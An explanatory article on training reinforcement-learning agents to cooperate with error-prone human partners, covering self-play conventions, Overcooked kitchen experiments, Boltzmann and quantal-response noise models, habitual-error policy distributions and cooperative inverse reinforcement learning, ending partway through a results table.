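# Training reinforcement-learning agents to work with error-prone human partners

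## Why a partner's mistakes matter in cooperative games

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Programs for chess, Go and poker reached superhuman strength largely by playing against copies of themselves, but this method alone generally doesn't produce good teammates for people. People make mistakes, fall into habits, want things the task does not reward, and change how they play once they know their partner. An agent trained only with copies of itself has had no practice with these behaviours.

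### Shared rewards and strangers

The usual formal setting is the two-player Markov game. At every time step the game is in some state, both players choose an action, and the state and the two actions together determine the reward and the odds of each possible next state. In a common-payoff game both players receive the same reward. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, define the quantity that the agent should maximise, which in slightly simplified notation is

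J(A, H) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ) ]

Here A is the agent's policy and H is the person's, sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ and hₜ are their actions, R is the reward, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over all the randomness in the game. A best response to H is the policy A that maximizes J while H stays fixed. The formula includes the person's actions but not the reasons for them.

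If the designer knew H, training the agent would be ordinary reinforcement learning, with the person as part of the environment. Usually nobody knows H, so self-play uses the agent itself in place of the person. One training process controls both players and improves both policies until they work well together.

Agents trained by self-play can do excellently together and still be useless to anyone else. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a game in which two players who cannot talk each pull one of ten levers, scoring 1 point if they pull the same one. One self-play pair might settle on the fourth lever and score 1 every time, while a pair from another training run settles on the seventh. Each pair has found a convention, one of several equally good ways to share a task, and it works only if both partners follow it. A player from one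 pair therefore scores nothing with a player from the other. Testing agents with partners from separate training runs is called cross-play.

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1.0 and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two strangers should both pull the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest. Choosing at random among the other nine scores an average of 1/9, or about 0.11. The self-play agents never learned to pull the 0.9 lever. They scored 1.0 with their training partners but failed with independently trained ones. Agents trained to allow for a partner who labels the levers differently scored 0.9 with both kinds of partner.

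Zero-shot coordination means working with a partner never met in training, with no practice together. Hu and colleagues used the term more narrowly, assuming that the partner had also prepared for meeting strangers. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) likewise restricts it to rational partners, yet describes zero-shot coordination as a key benchmark for work with humans. A person may know the sensible convention and still choose the wrong action. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, object to zero-shot methods because these methods assume a rational human. A good cross-play score between agents is therefore only indirect evidence of how either would do with a person.

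### Two small game trees

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) explains why conventions did not hurt the Go programs. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, all optimal policies are interchangeable, so it does not matter which one training finds, at least against an optimal opponent. The choice does matter for two robots on a collision course. If separate self-play runs have taught each of them to swerve left or right at random, they crash half the time.

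The clearest explanation of why mistakes matter is a pair of game trees in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019). In both trees, the agent moves left or right, then the human moves left or right, and the game ends with a reward.

In the zero-sum tree, the human wants to minimize the agent's payoff. If the agent goes right, a competent human will then go left, leaving the agent with 3. The agent can't expect more than 3 by going left, so it goes right. If the human then mistakenly goes right too, the agent gets 7.

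In the common-payoff tree, both players receive the same payoff, so both want it to be high. The agent goes left because that branch contains an 8, which it assumes the human will pick. The human mistakenly picks the other leaf, and both get 1, the lowest payoff in the tree.

The asymmetry in this example holds generally. Let R(a, h) be the payoff when the agent chooses a and the human responds with h. In a zero-sum game, the agent chooses the a with the largest worst-case payoff, the minimum of R(a, h) over h. An opponent's mistakes can raise the payoff above that minimum but never push it below. In a cooperative game, an agent that assumes a perfect partner chooses the a with the largest best-case payoff, the maximum of R(a, h) over h. If the partner deviates from the best response, the payoff stays the same or falls, and the agent's choice rule doesn't limit how far it can fall.

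The agent's best move depends on how often its partner errs. Suppose going right in the second tree always gives 5, and that after the agent goes left, the human gets 1 instead of 8 with probability ε. Going left is then worth 8(1 − ε) + 1ε = 8 − 7ε on average, which is more than 5 only if ε is below 3/7, or about 43%. An agent that assumes its partner is perfect treats ε as zero, so it always goes left, even with a partner so careless that going right would be better. In *Into the Minds of the Chefs*, Ruhdorfer (2023) similarly describes the remedy as looking for the best move given the partner's likely move.

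Some evidence points the other way. Carroll and colleagues note that teams of humans and self-play agents had done well in Dota and Capture the Flag, two video games that need teamwork. They suspect that the agents were strong enough players to do well with almost any teammates. To separate coordination from individual strength, they built a game in which even a strong player gets little done without their partner.

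### The Overcooked kitchen

Most experiments on this subject use a simplified version of the commercial video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, scoop it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup delivered earns both players 20 points, and the aim is to deliver as many as possible within the time limit, which was 400 steps in the original experiments. At each step, a player can move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact", which picks up, puts down or serves depending on the tile in front of the player. Dispensers supply unlimited onions and dishes. Both players see the whole kitchen, and they cannot stand on the same tile, as *CooT* (2025) reminds its participants.

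(One detail varies between versions. In the original the pot starts by itself once the third onion is in, while a later version of the software requires an extra "interact". Yu and colleagues took the extra step out again because it changed the game so much for human players.)

Carroll and colleagues give an example of how a team can go wrong in this kitchen. A soup is ready in one pot, and another pot still needs an onion. The best plan is for the person to add the onion and the agent to deliver the soup, because each is better placed for that task. But the person is standing near the dishes and evidently means to fetch one. An agent that assumes its partner is optimal expects the person to turn round for the onion, so it keeps walking towards its own dish dispenser. As a result, both cooks go for a dish and neither gets the onion.

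The five standard layouts each pose a different coordination problem:

- Cramped Room is a small shared space where the cooks easily bump into each other. The difficulty is mostly one of movement.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook shorter routes to some of the stations, so the pair does best if each plays to its own strengths. Ruhdorfer describes a self-play pair here in which the right-hand agent only ever loads onions and the left-hand one only ever delivers. With a left-hand partner who does not deliver, the right-hand agent does not deliver either, and the team scores zero.
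- Coordination Ring makes the cooks travel between two opposite corners without blocking each other. Both can go round clockwise or both anticlockwise, which is a convention in the same sense as the choice of lever.
- In Forced Coordination neither cook can serve a soup alone. Collisions stop being a problem, and everything depends on a joint plan.
- Counter Circuit has a long way round and a shortcut that is easy to miss: pass the onions across the counter to the pot instead of carrying them.

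Carroll and colleagues found that, in three of these five kitchens, an agent trained with a model of recorded human play scored higher with real people than self-play agents did. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still reports cross-play results on all five kitchens, along with tests on human proxies (models that stand in for a person). *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tests its agents with real people in the same five kitchens and finds that teams with a human generally score below teams of two agents. It attributes the difference to how much Overcooked experience the participants had.

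### Five kinds of departure

"Suboptimal" covers a lot of different behaviour, and an agent that handles one kind well may handle another badly.

A random slip is an error independent of earlier errors. For example, a player might mean to go left but press right, and the next press is as likely to be correct as any other.

Repeated mistakes differ from independent ones because they can be predicted from a person's past behavior. Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of a person who walks to work by one of three routes. Route B is the best, but the person takes route A four days in a row. A model that treats errors as independent still predicts route B on the fifth day with high confidence, because it assumes that earlier errors don't make another more likely. A model that assumes people behave consistently predicts route A.

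Some partners play well but pursue a different goal. Yu and colleagues describe such a person as maximising a hidden reward, which the agent cannot see and which may differ from the task's reward. For example, a cook who avoids onions because they dislike them is not making a mistake by their own standards.

Low skill is broader than a single bad habit. The novice is slow, misses the shortcut over the counter, and may not know all the rules. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) summarises Herbert Simon's classic account, in which people with limited time, knowledge and capacity for computation "satisfice", meaning that they take the first option that is good enough and stop looking for the best. A partner is boundedly rational when such limits keep them from reliably choosing the best action. The term covers slips and habits as well as inexperience, but not preferences,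 such as those of the cook who dislikes onions.

The last kind of departure is in how people respond to the agent. Some ignore it, while others react to everything it does and learn as they play. Carroll and colleagues saw people work out during a game that the agent would carry soup along only one path, and then stay off that path. A fixed policy H describes people who ignore the agent well enough. But when people react to the agent, their behaviour depends partly on what it does, so the agent can change their behaviour by changing its own.

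### One walk to the tomatoes

Yu and colleagues added a kitchen called Distant Tomato, and their experiments in it concern partners who have their own preferences. A soup of three onions and a soup of three tomatoes are each worth 20 points, while a soup that mixes the two is worth nothing. The tomato soup cooks in 10 steps instead of 20, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is the better choice overall. Suppose the pot is empty and the agent sees its partner walk past the onions to the tomatoes.

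The tomato may have been a slip, in which case the cook's next trip will probably be for onions and the agent should stay with onion soup. But the cook may prefer tomatoes, and then the agent should switch. Making tomato soup takes some extra walking, but adding onions to this cook's tomatoes would ruin the soup.

A single trip for tomatoes may not show whether a cook wants tomato soup or made a mistake. Suppose nine cooks in ten want onions but fetch tomatoes by accident on one trip in ten, while the tenth cook wants tomatoes and fetches them on nine trips in ten. After one tomato trip, the two explanations are equally likely (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9). After a second, a preference for tomatoes is nine times as likely as two accidents. Before seeing a second trip, the agent could reasonably fetch a dish, which either soup will need.

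More observation does not always distinguish a mistake from a preference, though. A cook who wrongly believes that tomato soup is worth double will also fetch tomatoes nine times in ten, just like the tomato lover. As long as both keep behaving this way, the agent's best response to them is the same, because J depends only on what the partner does. But if the score display shows that both soups are worth 20, the mistaken cook may switch to onions, and the agent should be ready to follow, while the tomato lover will keep fetching tomatoes. And if the aim is to help the person rather than to maximize the score, the agent should correct the mistaken cook's belief but help the tomato lover get tomatoes.

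If the partner is a novice who does not yet know that mixed soups are worthless, matching the current tomato is not enough, because the next item could be an onion. The agent does better to load the pot itself and leave the dishes and deliveries to the novice, at least for the first few soups. Alternatively, the partner may have chosen a tomato because the agent was blocking the onion dispenser, in which case the agent should step aside. Stepping aside helps only if the partner reacts to the agent. A partner who ignores the agent would have gone to the tomatoes anyway, so the agent must do all the adapting.

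Observation alone cannot always distinguish these cases, even in principle. Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed policy, some hidden reward exists under which that policy is an equilibrium strategy. The behaviour of a slip-prone or clumsy cook who does not adapt can therefore always be explained as the result of unusual tastes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, go further. They model a person as a reward and a "planner", the process that turns the reward into behaviour, and show that even if an observer knows the person's whole policy, any reward fits it given a suitable planner. The tomato cook might want nothing and walk to the tomatoes regardless, want precisely each step taken, or want the exact opposite and always choose the worst actions for getting it. Favouring the simplest explanation does not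 solve the problem, because strange explanations like these are among the simplest. It does help to add an assumption, not drawn from the observed behaviour, about how people err or what they tend to want.

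## Partners who make random errors

The simplest way to prepare an agent for a partner's mistakes is to train it with a partner that makes them. A designer takes a policy that plays well, makes it choose wrong actions some of the time, and trains the agent as a best response to this error-prone policy. The designer chooses how often the partner errs and which errors it makes. Changing which errors the partner makes can change the agent's strategy even if the number of errors stays about the same.

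### Two kinds of noise

In the simpler model, the partner errs at a fixed rate. Given two actions, they take the better one with probability 1 − e and the worse one with probability e, so they are perfect at e = 0 and choose at random at e = 1/2. With more than two actions, programmers usually have the partner pick uniformly at random with some small probability and take the best action otherwise, a rule called ε-greedy. The probability of an error doesn't depend on how much harm it does, so a disastrous mistake is as likely as a trivial one.

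A Boltzmann-rational partner makes costly errors less often. They choose action a with probability

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b))

Here Q(a) is the value of action a, meaning the total reward that the partner can expect after taking it, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over every available action b. For two actions whose values differ by Δ points, the chance of picking the worse one is

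P(error) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

When β = 0, the partner chooses the worse of two actions half the time, however large the difference in points, Δ. As β grows, the probability of this error falls towards zero for any Δ above zero. At β = 0.5, the partner chooses the worse action 38% of the time when the difference is one point and 0.7% of the time when it is ten.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace the idea to psychology experiments in which people compared two lights or two sounds and answered erratically when the two were close in strength. An early rule made the chance of each choice proportional to its payoff. That rule did not work for negative payoffs, and adding the same constant to every payoff changed its predictions. The exponential version has neither problem, but its predictions still change if every payoff is multiplied by the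 same number. If a soup counted for 1 point instead of 20, β would have to be 20 times as large to describe the same cook, so values of β from different studies are comparable only if the payoffs are on the same scale.

### When to play safe

In a variant of the earlier common-payoff game, going left still scores 8 points if the partner then chooses well and 1 if not, but going right now scores 7 or 3 instead of a certain 5. A mistake by the partner therefore loses 7 points on the left but only 4 on the right.

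If the partner makes errors at a fixed rate e, left is still worth 8 − 7e on average, while right is worth 7 − 4e. The agent should switch to right, the safer choice, when e exceeds 1/3.

A Boltzmann partner errs less often after left than after right, because an error after left loses more reward. Left is now worth 8 − 7/(1 + exp(7β)) and right is worth 7 − 4/(1 + exp(4β)). The two are equal at about β = 0.062, where the partner is already close to random, and the agent should go right only when β is below that.

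| β | Errors after left | Errors after right | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| 0.062 | 39% | 44% | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 40% | 5.68 | 5.39 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 12% | 7.79 | 6.52 |

The form of the noise can therefore change the learned strategy, even for the same partner. A designer who watches the partner with β = 0.1 equally often on each side and fits a single error rate gets about 37%. That is above 1/3, so the agent learns to go right and scores 5.39 per game, when going left would have earned 5.68.

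The designer can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose a partner errs 35% of the time everywhere, but the designer has watched them only after the agent goes right and fits β to those observations. The model then predicts a 25% error rate after the agent goes left, so the agent wrongly goes left. Here it loses only 0.05 points per game, but with higher stakes it could lose far more.

With a fixed error rate, the average loss from a partner's choice is eΔ, which grows without limit as the stakes, Δ, rise. With a Boltzmann partner, the average loss is Δ/(1 + exp(βΔ)), which peaks at about 0.28/β when Δ is about 1.28/β and then shrinks. An agent trained with a Boltzmann partner therefore loses most, on average, from moderately harmful errors, and has almost no reason to avoid situations where a single error would be disastrous.

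A Boltzmann partner is less likely to make an error that loses more points. This is fine if people really do take more care when more is at stake, but dangerous if some of their errors come from pressing the wrong key, which can happen whether the error loses one point or a thousand. At β = 0.5, the Boltzmann formula puts the chance of a 1,000-point error at practically zero, while a 1% chance of pressing the wrong key would make the average loss 10 points. A designer who suspects both kinds of error can combine the models by giving a Boltzmann partner a small fixed chance of pressing the wrong key.

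### When both players are noisy

In the left-or-right game, the partner sees the agent's move before choosing, so they don't have to allow for the agent's mistakes. When two people act at the same time, each has to allow for the other's mistakes. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) provides a way to model such situations.

In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, each player's policy is a best response to the other's. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player chooses better actions more often than worse ones, and judges which are better by assuming that the other player does the same. The equilibrium is a fixed point, meaning that if both players apply the noisy choice rule to the expected payoffs implied by their choice probabilities, they get the same probabilities back. In the logit version, the rule is the Boltzmann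 formula, with β usually written λ. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium exists. They also showed that as the noise goes to zero, the logit version approaches Nash equilibria and, in almost all games, selects one of them.

A convention shows how one player's noise feeds the other's. Suppose two cooks each choose a direction round the Coordination Ring kitchen at the same moment, scoring 1 point if they match and 0 otherwise, and their convention is to go clockwise. If one keeps to it with probability p, clockwise is worth p to the other and anticlockwise is worth 1 − p. The logit equilibrium is then a solution of

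p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2p − 1)))

At β = 3, a cook with a perfect partner would go the wrong way 4.7% of the time. But the partner errs too, which makes going clockwise a little less valuable and errors more common. This feedback continues until both cooks err 7.1% of the time. At β = 2, a cook with a perfect partner would err only 12% of the time, but the same feedback continues until both cooks choose at random and the convention disappears.

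Some evidence suggests that people allow for each other's errors in roughly this way. Goeree and colleagues describe a game in which two players pass a tray of money back and forth until one takes it. The first player can take $4 and leave $1, or pass. The second can then take $8 and leave $2, and the amounts keep growing. Both know how many rounds there are, and reasoning backwards from the last one shows that the first player should take the money at once. In experiments, fewer than 10% did. If $16 is waiting on the first player's next turn, passing earns the first player more on average as long as the second player has more than a 1 in 7 chance of passing too. Players took the money more readily when thousands of dollars were at stake, which fits the idea that they respond to costs, but most still passed at the first opportunity. Some of them may have been generous. *Quantal Response Equilibria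 for Extensive Form Games* (1998) extends the equilibrium to games like this one, in which players take turns.

Quantal responses also suit learning algorithms. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), who add risk aversion to the quantal response equilibrium in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, point out that a tiny error in the estimated payoffs can make a Nash solution jump to a different strategy. A logit response shifts only slightly. For a single choice, the logit response is exactly the policy that maximizes expected payoff plus 1/β times entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. Many reinforcement-learning programs already include an entropy bonus, so a designer can train a noisy partner with standard tools.

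A designer can prepare an agent to work with people by training it as a best response to a partner whose choices are noisy, without adding noise to the agent's own choices.

### A robot that has to guess the recipe

When a partner's actions are the agent's only evidence of what to do, an error can mislead the agent as well as waste time. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) studied this in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated cooking task. A human and a robot prepare ingredients together, and both score 1 if they finish the right recipe and 0 otherwise. Only the human knows the recipe, and the human cannot name it, so the robot has to infer it from the ingredients the human prepares.

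The method computes the robot's plan backwards from the end of the task. At each step, the planner already has the robot's intended response to every action that the human might take, so it can calculate the value of each of those actions. To plan for a perfect human, it uses the largest value. To plan for a noisy one, it uses an average weighted by the human's choice probabilities, which can come from the Boltzmann formula or from any other rule based on the values. (The method is also fast. With three recipes it took 0.11 seconds, against 395 for the earlier exact method.)

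The experiment varied the simulated human in two ways. Some humans took into account what the robot would infer from their actions. Suppose a sandwich needs one meat and two breads, while soup needs one meat, one bread and two tomatoes, and the robot starts with meat. A human who wants soup prepares tomatoes, which no sandwich contains. A human who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn, and the robot can infer this preference because a human who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes. Other humans cooked as if they were alone. One who wanted soup might start with bread, which both dishes need, so the robot would not learn which dish the human wanted.

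Malik and colleagues used a perfect and a Boltzmann version of both the teaching human and the solitary human. They prepared a robot for each of these four humans, then paired every robot with every human, using three ingredients and four recipes. The table shows the share of meals each pair made correctly.

| Actual human | Robot expects perfect teacher | Robot expects noisy teacher | Robot expects perfect solitary cook | Robot expects noisy solitary cook |
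|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect teacher | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.754 |
| Noisy teacher | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.972 | 0.752 |
| Perfect solitary cook | 0.743 | 0.686 | 0.698 | 0.667 |
| Noisy solitary cook | 0.357 | 0.409 | 0.378 | 0.484 |

Robots paired with a noisy teacher had nearly the same success rate whether they expected a perfect teacher (0.961) or a noisy one (0.969). No robot paired with a noisy solitary cook did better than 0.484. Averaged over the four robots, noise lowered the success rate by under 3 percentage points with teachers and by 29 with solitary cooks. Most of the gap therefore came from the human's behavior, which the robot's designer does not control.

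The robot's assumptions about its partner still made some difference. With the noisy solitary cook, the robot prepared for that partner succeeded in 48% of meals, while the robot that expected a perfect teacher succeeded in 36%. But assuming the worst about a partner was not a safe default. The same preparation lowered success with both kinds of teacher to about 75%, presumably because the robot treated their deliberate signals as weak evidence.

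Part of the teachers' advantage may come from the Boltzmann formula itself. An action that misleads the robot can ruin the meal, so a teacher assigns it a low value and rarely chooses it. A solitary cook ignores the robot's confusion when valuing actions, so the same action can seem harmless. At equal β, the teacher would make fewer errors that mislead the robot. This can't be the whole explanation, because teaching also made success higher and less sensitive to errors in a follow-up experiment that included humans with fixed error rates of 1% and 10%.

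These humans were all simulated. In a pilot study with 12 people, Malik and colleagues compared a robot that expected people to teach it with one that expected them to act as if they were cooking alone, and told the participants which was which. The robot that expected teaching did clearly better only when there were five possible recipes. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it. Many said they behaved much the same with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. This suggests some people teach without being asked, though ten of the participants had technical backgrounds and each task lasted only two steps.

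### Errors that do not average out

Both noise models sample each error independently, so over a long game the errors tend to average out. A partner who errs on 10% of 400 steps makes about 40 errors, give or take 6, so nearly all such partners look the same by the end. The agent learns to recover from isolated slips but gets no practice at working out what a particular partner keeps doing wrong. A novice who never notices the shortcut over the counter makes the same mistake on every trip. Raising e or lowering β does not reproduce this pattern, so Laidlaw and Dragan, among others, model repeated errors separately.

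A single β is also too crude, because nobody is equally reliable at everything. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes replacing the constant β with a function β(s), which can be high in situations that a person handles well and low in unfamiliar ones. The probability of a whole path through the task is then proportional to

exp(−Σ β(s)c(s))

where c(s) is the cost of being in state s and the sum runs over the states on the path. A cook could then be accurate at the pot and clumsy in a crowded corridor, and an agent trained with this cook could learn to keep the corridor clear.

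Errors are again hard to tell from preferences, because β(s) and c(s) appear only as a product. Carelessness near a spill and not minding wet shoes therefore have the same effect in the formula. Lerner suggests observing several people who have the same goal, and fitting one shared cost function but a separate β(s) for each person. The proposal has not been tested on human data. Letting β vary between people is sensible in any case, since *Quantal Response*, which concerns games in large populations, cites laboratory evidence that error rates differ from person to person.

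More flexibility also makes the model harder to refute. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proved that without further assumptions about the noise, quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any game where the players choose once and simultaneously. Goeree and colleagues reply that such a fit requires noise that favours some actions over others. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every action, a player with two options must choose the better one at least half the time.

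Using a separate β for every state makes the model much less predictive. With two actions, every error rate between zero and one half corresponds to some value of β, so the model predicts only that the partner will choose the better action more often than the other. The model can predict behaviour in unobserved states only if β(s) depends on something simple, such as distance.

### Drivers at a junction

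In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) modelled a car turning left across the path of an oncoming one. The drivers' interests differ because each wants to get through quickly, but neither wants a crash. Each driver chooses an acceleration from a short list by the logit rule, and β depends on the car's distance from the point where the paths cross.

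Lian and colleagues fitted the model to 819 frames of drone footage from two intersections in Florida, keeping back 30% for testing. The model predicted the drivers' accelerations correctly about 79% of the time on the test frames. The fitted β of the driver going straight rose as the car approached the crossing point, while the turning driver's β peaked 12 metres away from it, and a single β could not have represented either pattern.

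The benefits in simulation are less clear. Over 1,000 simulated encounters, the fitted model produced 19 collisions, a Nash equilibrium model 23, and a version with β fixed at 2 and untrained payoff weights 15. Differences this small could be chance, so they aren't evidence that a varying β makes driving safer. The fitted model cleared the junction faster than the Nash model, in 9.11 seconds on average against 10.20, but the untrained version took 9.17, so almost all of the gain came from using the logit rule rather than from fitting the model. Each car's acceleration was a blend of the most probable choice and the average over all choices. This smooths the driving, but it means the simulated drivers made no random errors, so the simulation didn't test how a car copes with another driver's sudden mistake.

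Traffic simulators for testing self-driving cars need simulated drivers who err in believable ways. In *EvoQRE*, Pham, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drivers towards a logit quantal response equilibrium and fitted β to recorded traffic. The fitted values were about 9.1 for merging onto a highway and 5.4 for left turns across traffic. Using a separate value for each type of scene improved the fit to human driving by 6% over a fixed value of 10. The average fitted value was 7.2, so part of that improvement may come from 10 being too high.

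Pham and colleagues also used β to control how dangerous the scenes were. With β at 2, cars came within three seconds of a collision in 34% of scenes, compared with 8% at β = 15. A developer can therefore lower β to give a self-driving car more near-misses to practise on. The experiments used recorded traffic and a learned simulator, with no human drivers reacting to the cars.

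## Partners who repeat the same errors

Independent noise cannot represent a commuter who takes the longer of two routes every day. The Boltzmann formula gives that route a probability of at most one half each day, so the probability of taking it ten days in a row is less than 1 in 1,000.

A partner who repeats the same error loses time, but an agent that notices the habit can plan around it. Suppose that in the Counter Circuit kitchen, half of all cooks always pass their onions across the counter and the other half always carry them the long way round. The agent does best if it can predict each onion's route, because it can then either wait at the counter or keep the corridor clear. If it knows only the average, it predicts correctly for about 10 onions out of 20. If it watches the first onion and expects the rest to go the same way, it is right 19.5 times on average. With cooks who pick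 a route at random for each onion, watching doesn't help, and the agent is again right about 10 times. Averaged across cooks, the habitual and random groups both take the long way half the time, so the error rate alone is not enough to distinguish them.

### A probability for every policy

Laidlaw and Dragan point out that the standard Boltzmann model amounts to a single noisy policy. The designer can compute that policy before meeting the person, so watching the person doesn't change the model's predictions.

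Their alternative, the Boltzmann policy distribution, assigns probabilities to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

Here π is a complete policy for the person, J(π) is its expected total discounted reward, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The person behaves as if they picked one policy at the start, with better policies more likely, and then kept to it. If that policy includes a mistake, the person tends to repeat it whenever they return to the same state.

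A partner's action in one state can also be evidence about what they will do in another. In Coordination Ring, a cook who turns clockwise at one corner and anticlockwise at the next makes no progress, so such policies have a low J and a low probability. After seeing the cook go clockwise at one corner, the agent can expect the same at the next.

The policies also need starting weights before the reward is considered, and a number α sets them. The smaller α is, the more these weights favour people who nearly always take the same action in a given state over people who vary. Overcooked has six actions, so each starts with a 17% chance if the reward is ignored. Seeing the person choose an action once raises the chance that they will repeat it in that state to 55% if α is 0.2, but only to 29% if α is 1. Laidlaw and Dragan found that 0.2 gave better predictions of real players in all three kitchens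 they tried.

### Two habits and Bayes' rule

After each action the person takes, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update the probability it assigns to each policy. It multiplies the old probability by the chance that the policy would have produced that action, then rescales the results to add up to 1. To predict the next action, it averages the policies' predictions, weighted by the updated probabilities.

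Suppose a person can have one of only two habits: taking the short route B on 80% of days and the long route A on the rest, or the reverse. The short-route habit starts out 19 times as likely, which is what the formula gives at β = 10 if that habit earns about 0.29 more reward and both have equal starting weights. Each day on route A then multiplies the odds of the long-route habit by 0.8/0.2 = 4.

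| Days on route A so far | Probability of the long-route habit | Chance of route A tomorrow | Same chance with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 23% | 23% |
| 1 | 17% | 30% | 23% |
| 2 | 46% | 47% | 23% |
| 3 | 77% | 66% | 23% |
| 4 | 93% | 76% | 23% |

A colleague who hopes to meet this person on the way should wait on route B for the first three mornings and on route A from the fourth. If the person takes route B on the fifth day, the odds of the long-route habit fall by a factor of four, and its probability drops from 93% back to 77%.

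### Making the calculation possible

A kitchen has far too many states to list every possible policy. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore trained a neural network with two inputs: the current state and a list of 1,000 random numbers, called z. The network outputs a probability for each action. Each z gives a different policy, so drawing a new z simulates a different person. In a small grid world where z had only two numbers, one came to control which side of an obstacle the person passed on the way to an apple tree, and the other came to control which side they passed on the way back.

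Training maximizes

β × (average J of the policies) + entropy

The first term favours policies that score well, and the entropy term favours variety, since otherwise the network could produce the same optimal policy for every z. Computing this entropy directly is impractical, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the first network's policies from policies drawn using only the starting weights. The first network loses reward when its policies are easy to recognise. The procedure needs a simulator and a known reward, but no human data.

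Laidlaw and Dragan tried two ways of updating predictions about a person during a game. The first keeps an estimate and a margin of error for each of the 1,000 numbers in z and adjusts them as the person acts. It was slow, and it predicted people less well than the second because it treats the numbers as independent. For the second, they sampled 50,000 policies, played out a game with each, and trained a transformer, a network that reads sequences, to predict each action from everything before it. The transformer can only do this well by using earlier actions as evidence about the policy, so it learns to approximate Bayes' rule without computing probabilities for z.

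### Predicting people and cooking with them

Laidlaw and Dragan first tested the method on simulated apple pickers who went round the obstacle on their usual side between 50% and 100% of the time. It predicted the pickers better than Boltzmann rationality did, especially the most consistent ones. It did better even at 50%, where the pickers chose a side at random, because the Boltzmann model still gave some probability to their turning back halfway, which they never did.

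The harder test used recordings of pairs of real people playing in three Overcooked kitchens, with each game lasting about 1,200 steps, or three minutes. Boltzmann rationality and a self-play agent predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing. The policy distribution, whose only data on human play came from the game in progress, predicted them almost as well as a behaviour-cloned model trained on other people's games.

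Most of the recorded actions were waits, though, which makes any model that predicts a lot of waiting look more accurate than it is. A version of the method that used random policies and ignored reward looked about as good as the real one until Laidlaw and Dragan removed the waits from the data. Without the waits, the cloned model was slightly more accurate than the policy distribution, and Boltzmann rationality improved but was still less accurate than both.

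Laidlaw and Dragan trained agents to cooperate by pairing them in every game with a new policy drawn from the distribution. They then tested each agent with a human proxy in 1,000 games from each arrangement of starting positions. Agents trained this way outscored those trained with a Boltzmann partner in all three kitchens and scored nearly as high as those trained with a cloned partner.

Agents that remembered the partner's earlier actions did about as well as agents that saw only the current state. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that memory made training harder. The proxy used as the test partner may also partly explain this result. It was a single policy fitted to many people's games, and it looked only at the current state, so it had no personal habits for the agent to discover. The advantage over Boltzmann training probably came from practice with many self-consistent partners rather than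 from adapting to the current one.

### Starting from good play and correcting it

The policy distribution is based on the assumption that people are nearer to optimal play than to random play. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, make the same assumption but add a little human data. They train a self-play agent on kitchens drawn from about 10 trillion possible layouts, then copy its network and continue training the copy to predict recorded human actions. An ordinary cloned model starts from random settings, which amounts to assuming that people act at random, so it has to learn even basic steps, such as putting onions in pots, from the recordings. The copied network can already cook, so it can use the recordings to learn how people differ from an expert. In a second version, Yang and colleagues train only the network's last layer on the human data.

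They tested the idea with simulated humans, which let them compare each model with the exact behaviour it was meant to copy. At every step, the simulated human picks the next task, such as fetching an onion, plans a path to it and takes the first step. Three settings make it imperfect:

- A waiting probability makes it stand still on some steps.
- Noise in low-level moves makes it sometimes step left when it should step right. Costlier wrong moves are rarer, as in the Boltzmann formula.
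- Noise in goals sometimes makes it choose a worse task, such as fetching an onion from a more distant dispenser.

Yang and colleagues fitted three versions to recordings of real players. In the table, lower prediction error means a closer match to people's actions, and a higher reward fraction means a closer match to their scores.

| Simulated human | Chance of waiting | Noise in moves | Noise in goals | Prediction error | Reward fraction |
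|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to waiting only | 0.50 | none | none | 1.62 | 0.631 |
| Fitted to actions | 0.45 | 0.286 | 0.072 | 1.81 | 0.318 |
| Fitted to reward | 0.04 | 0.249 | 0.070 | 3.19 | 0.805 |

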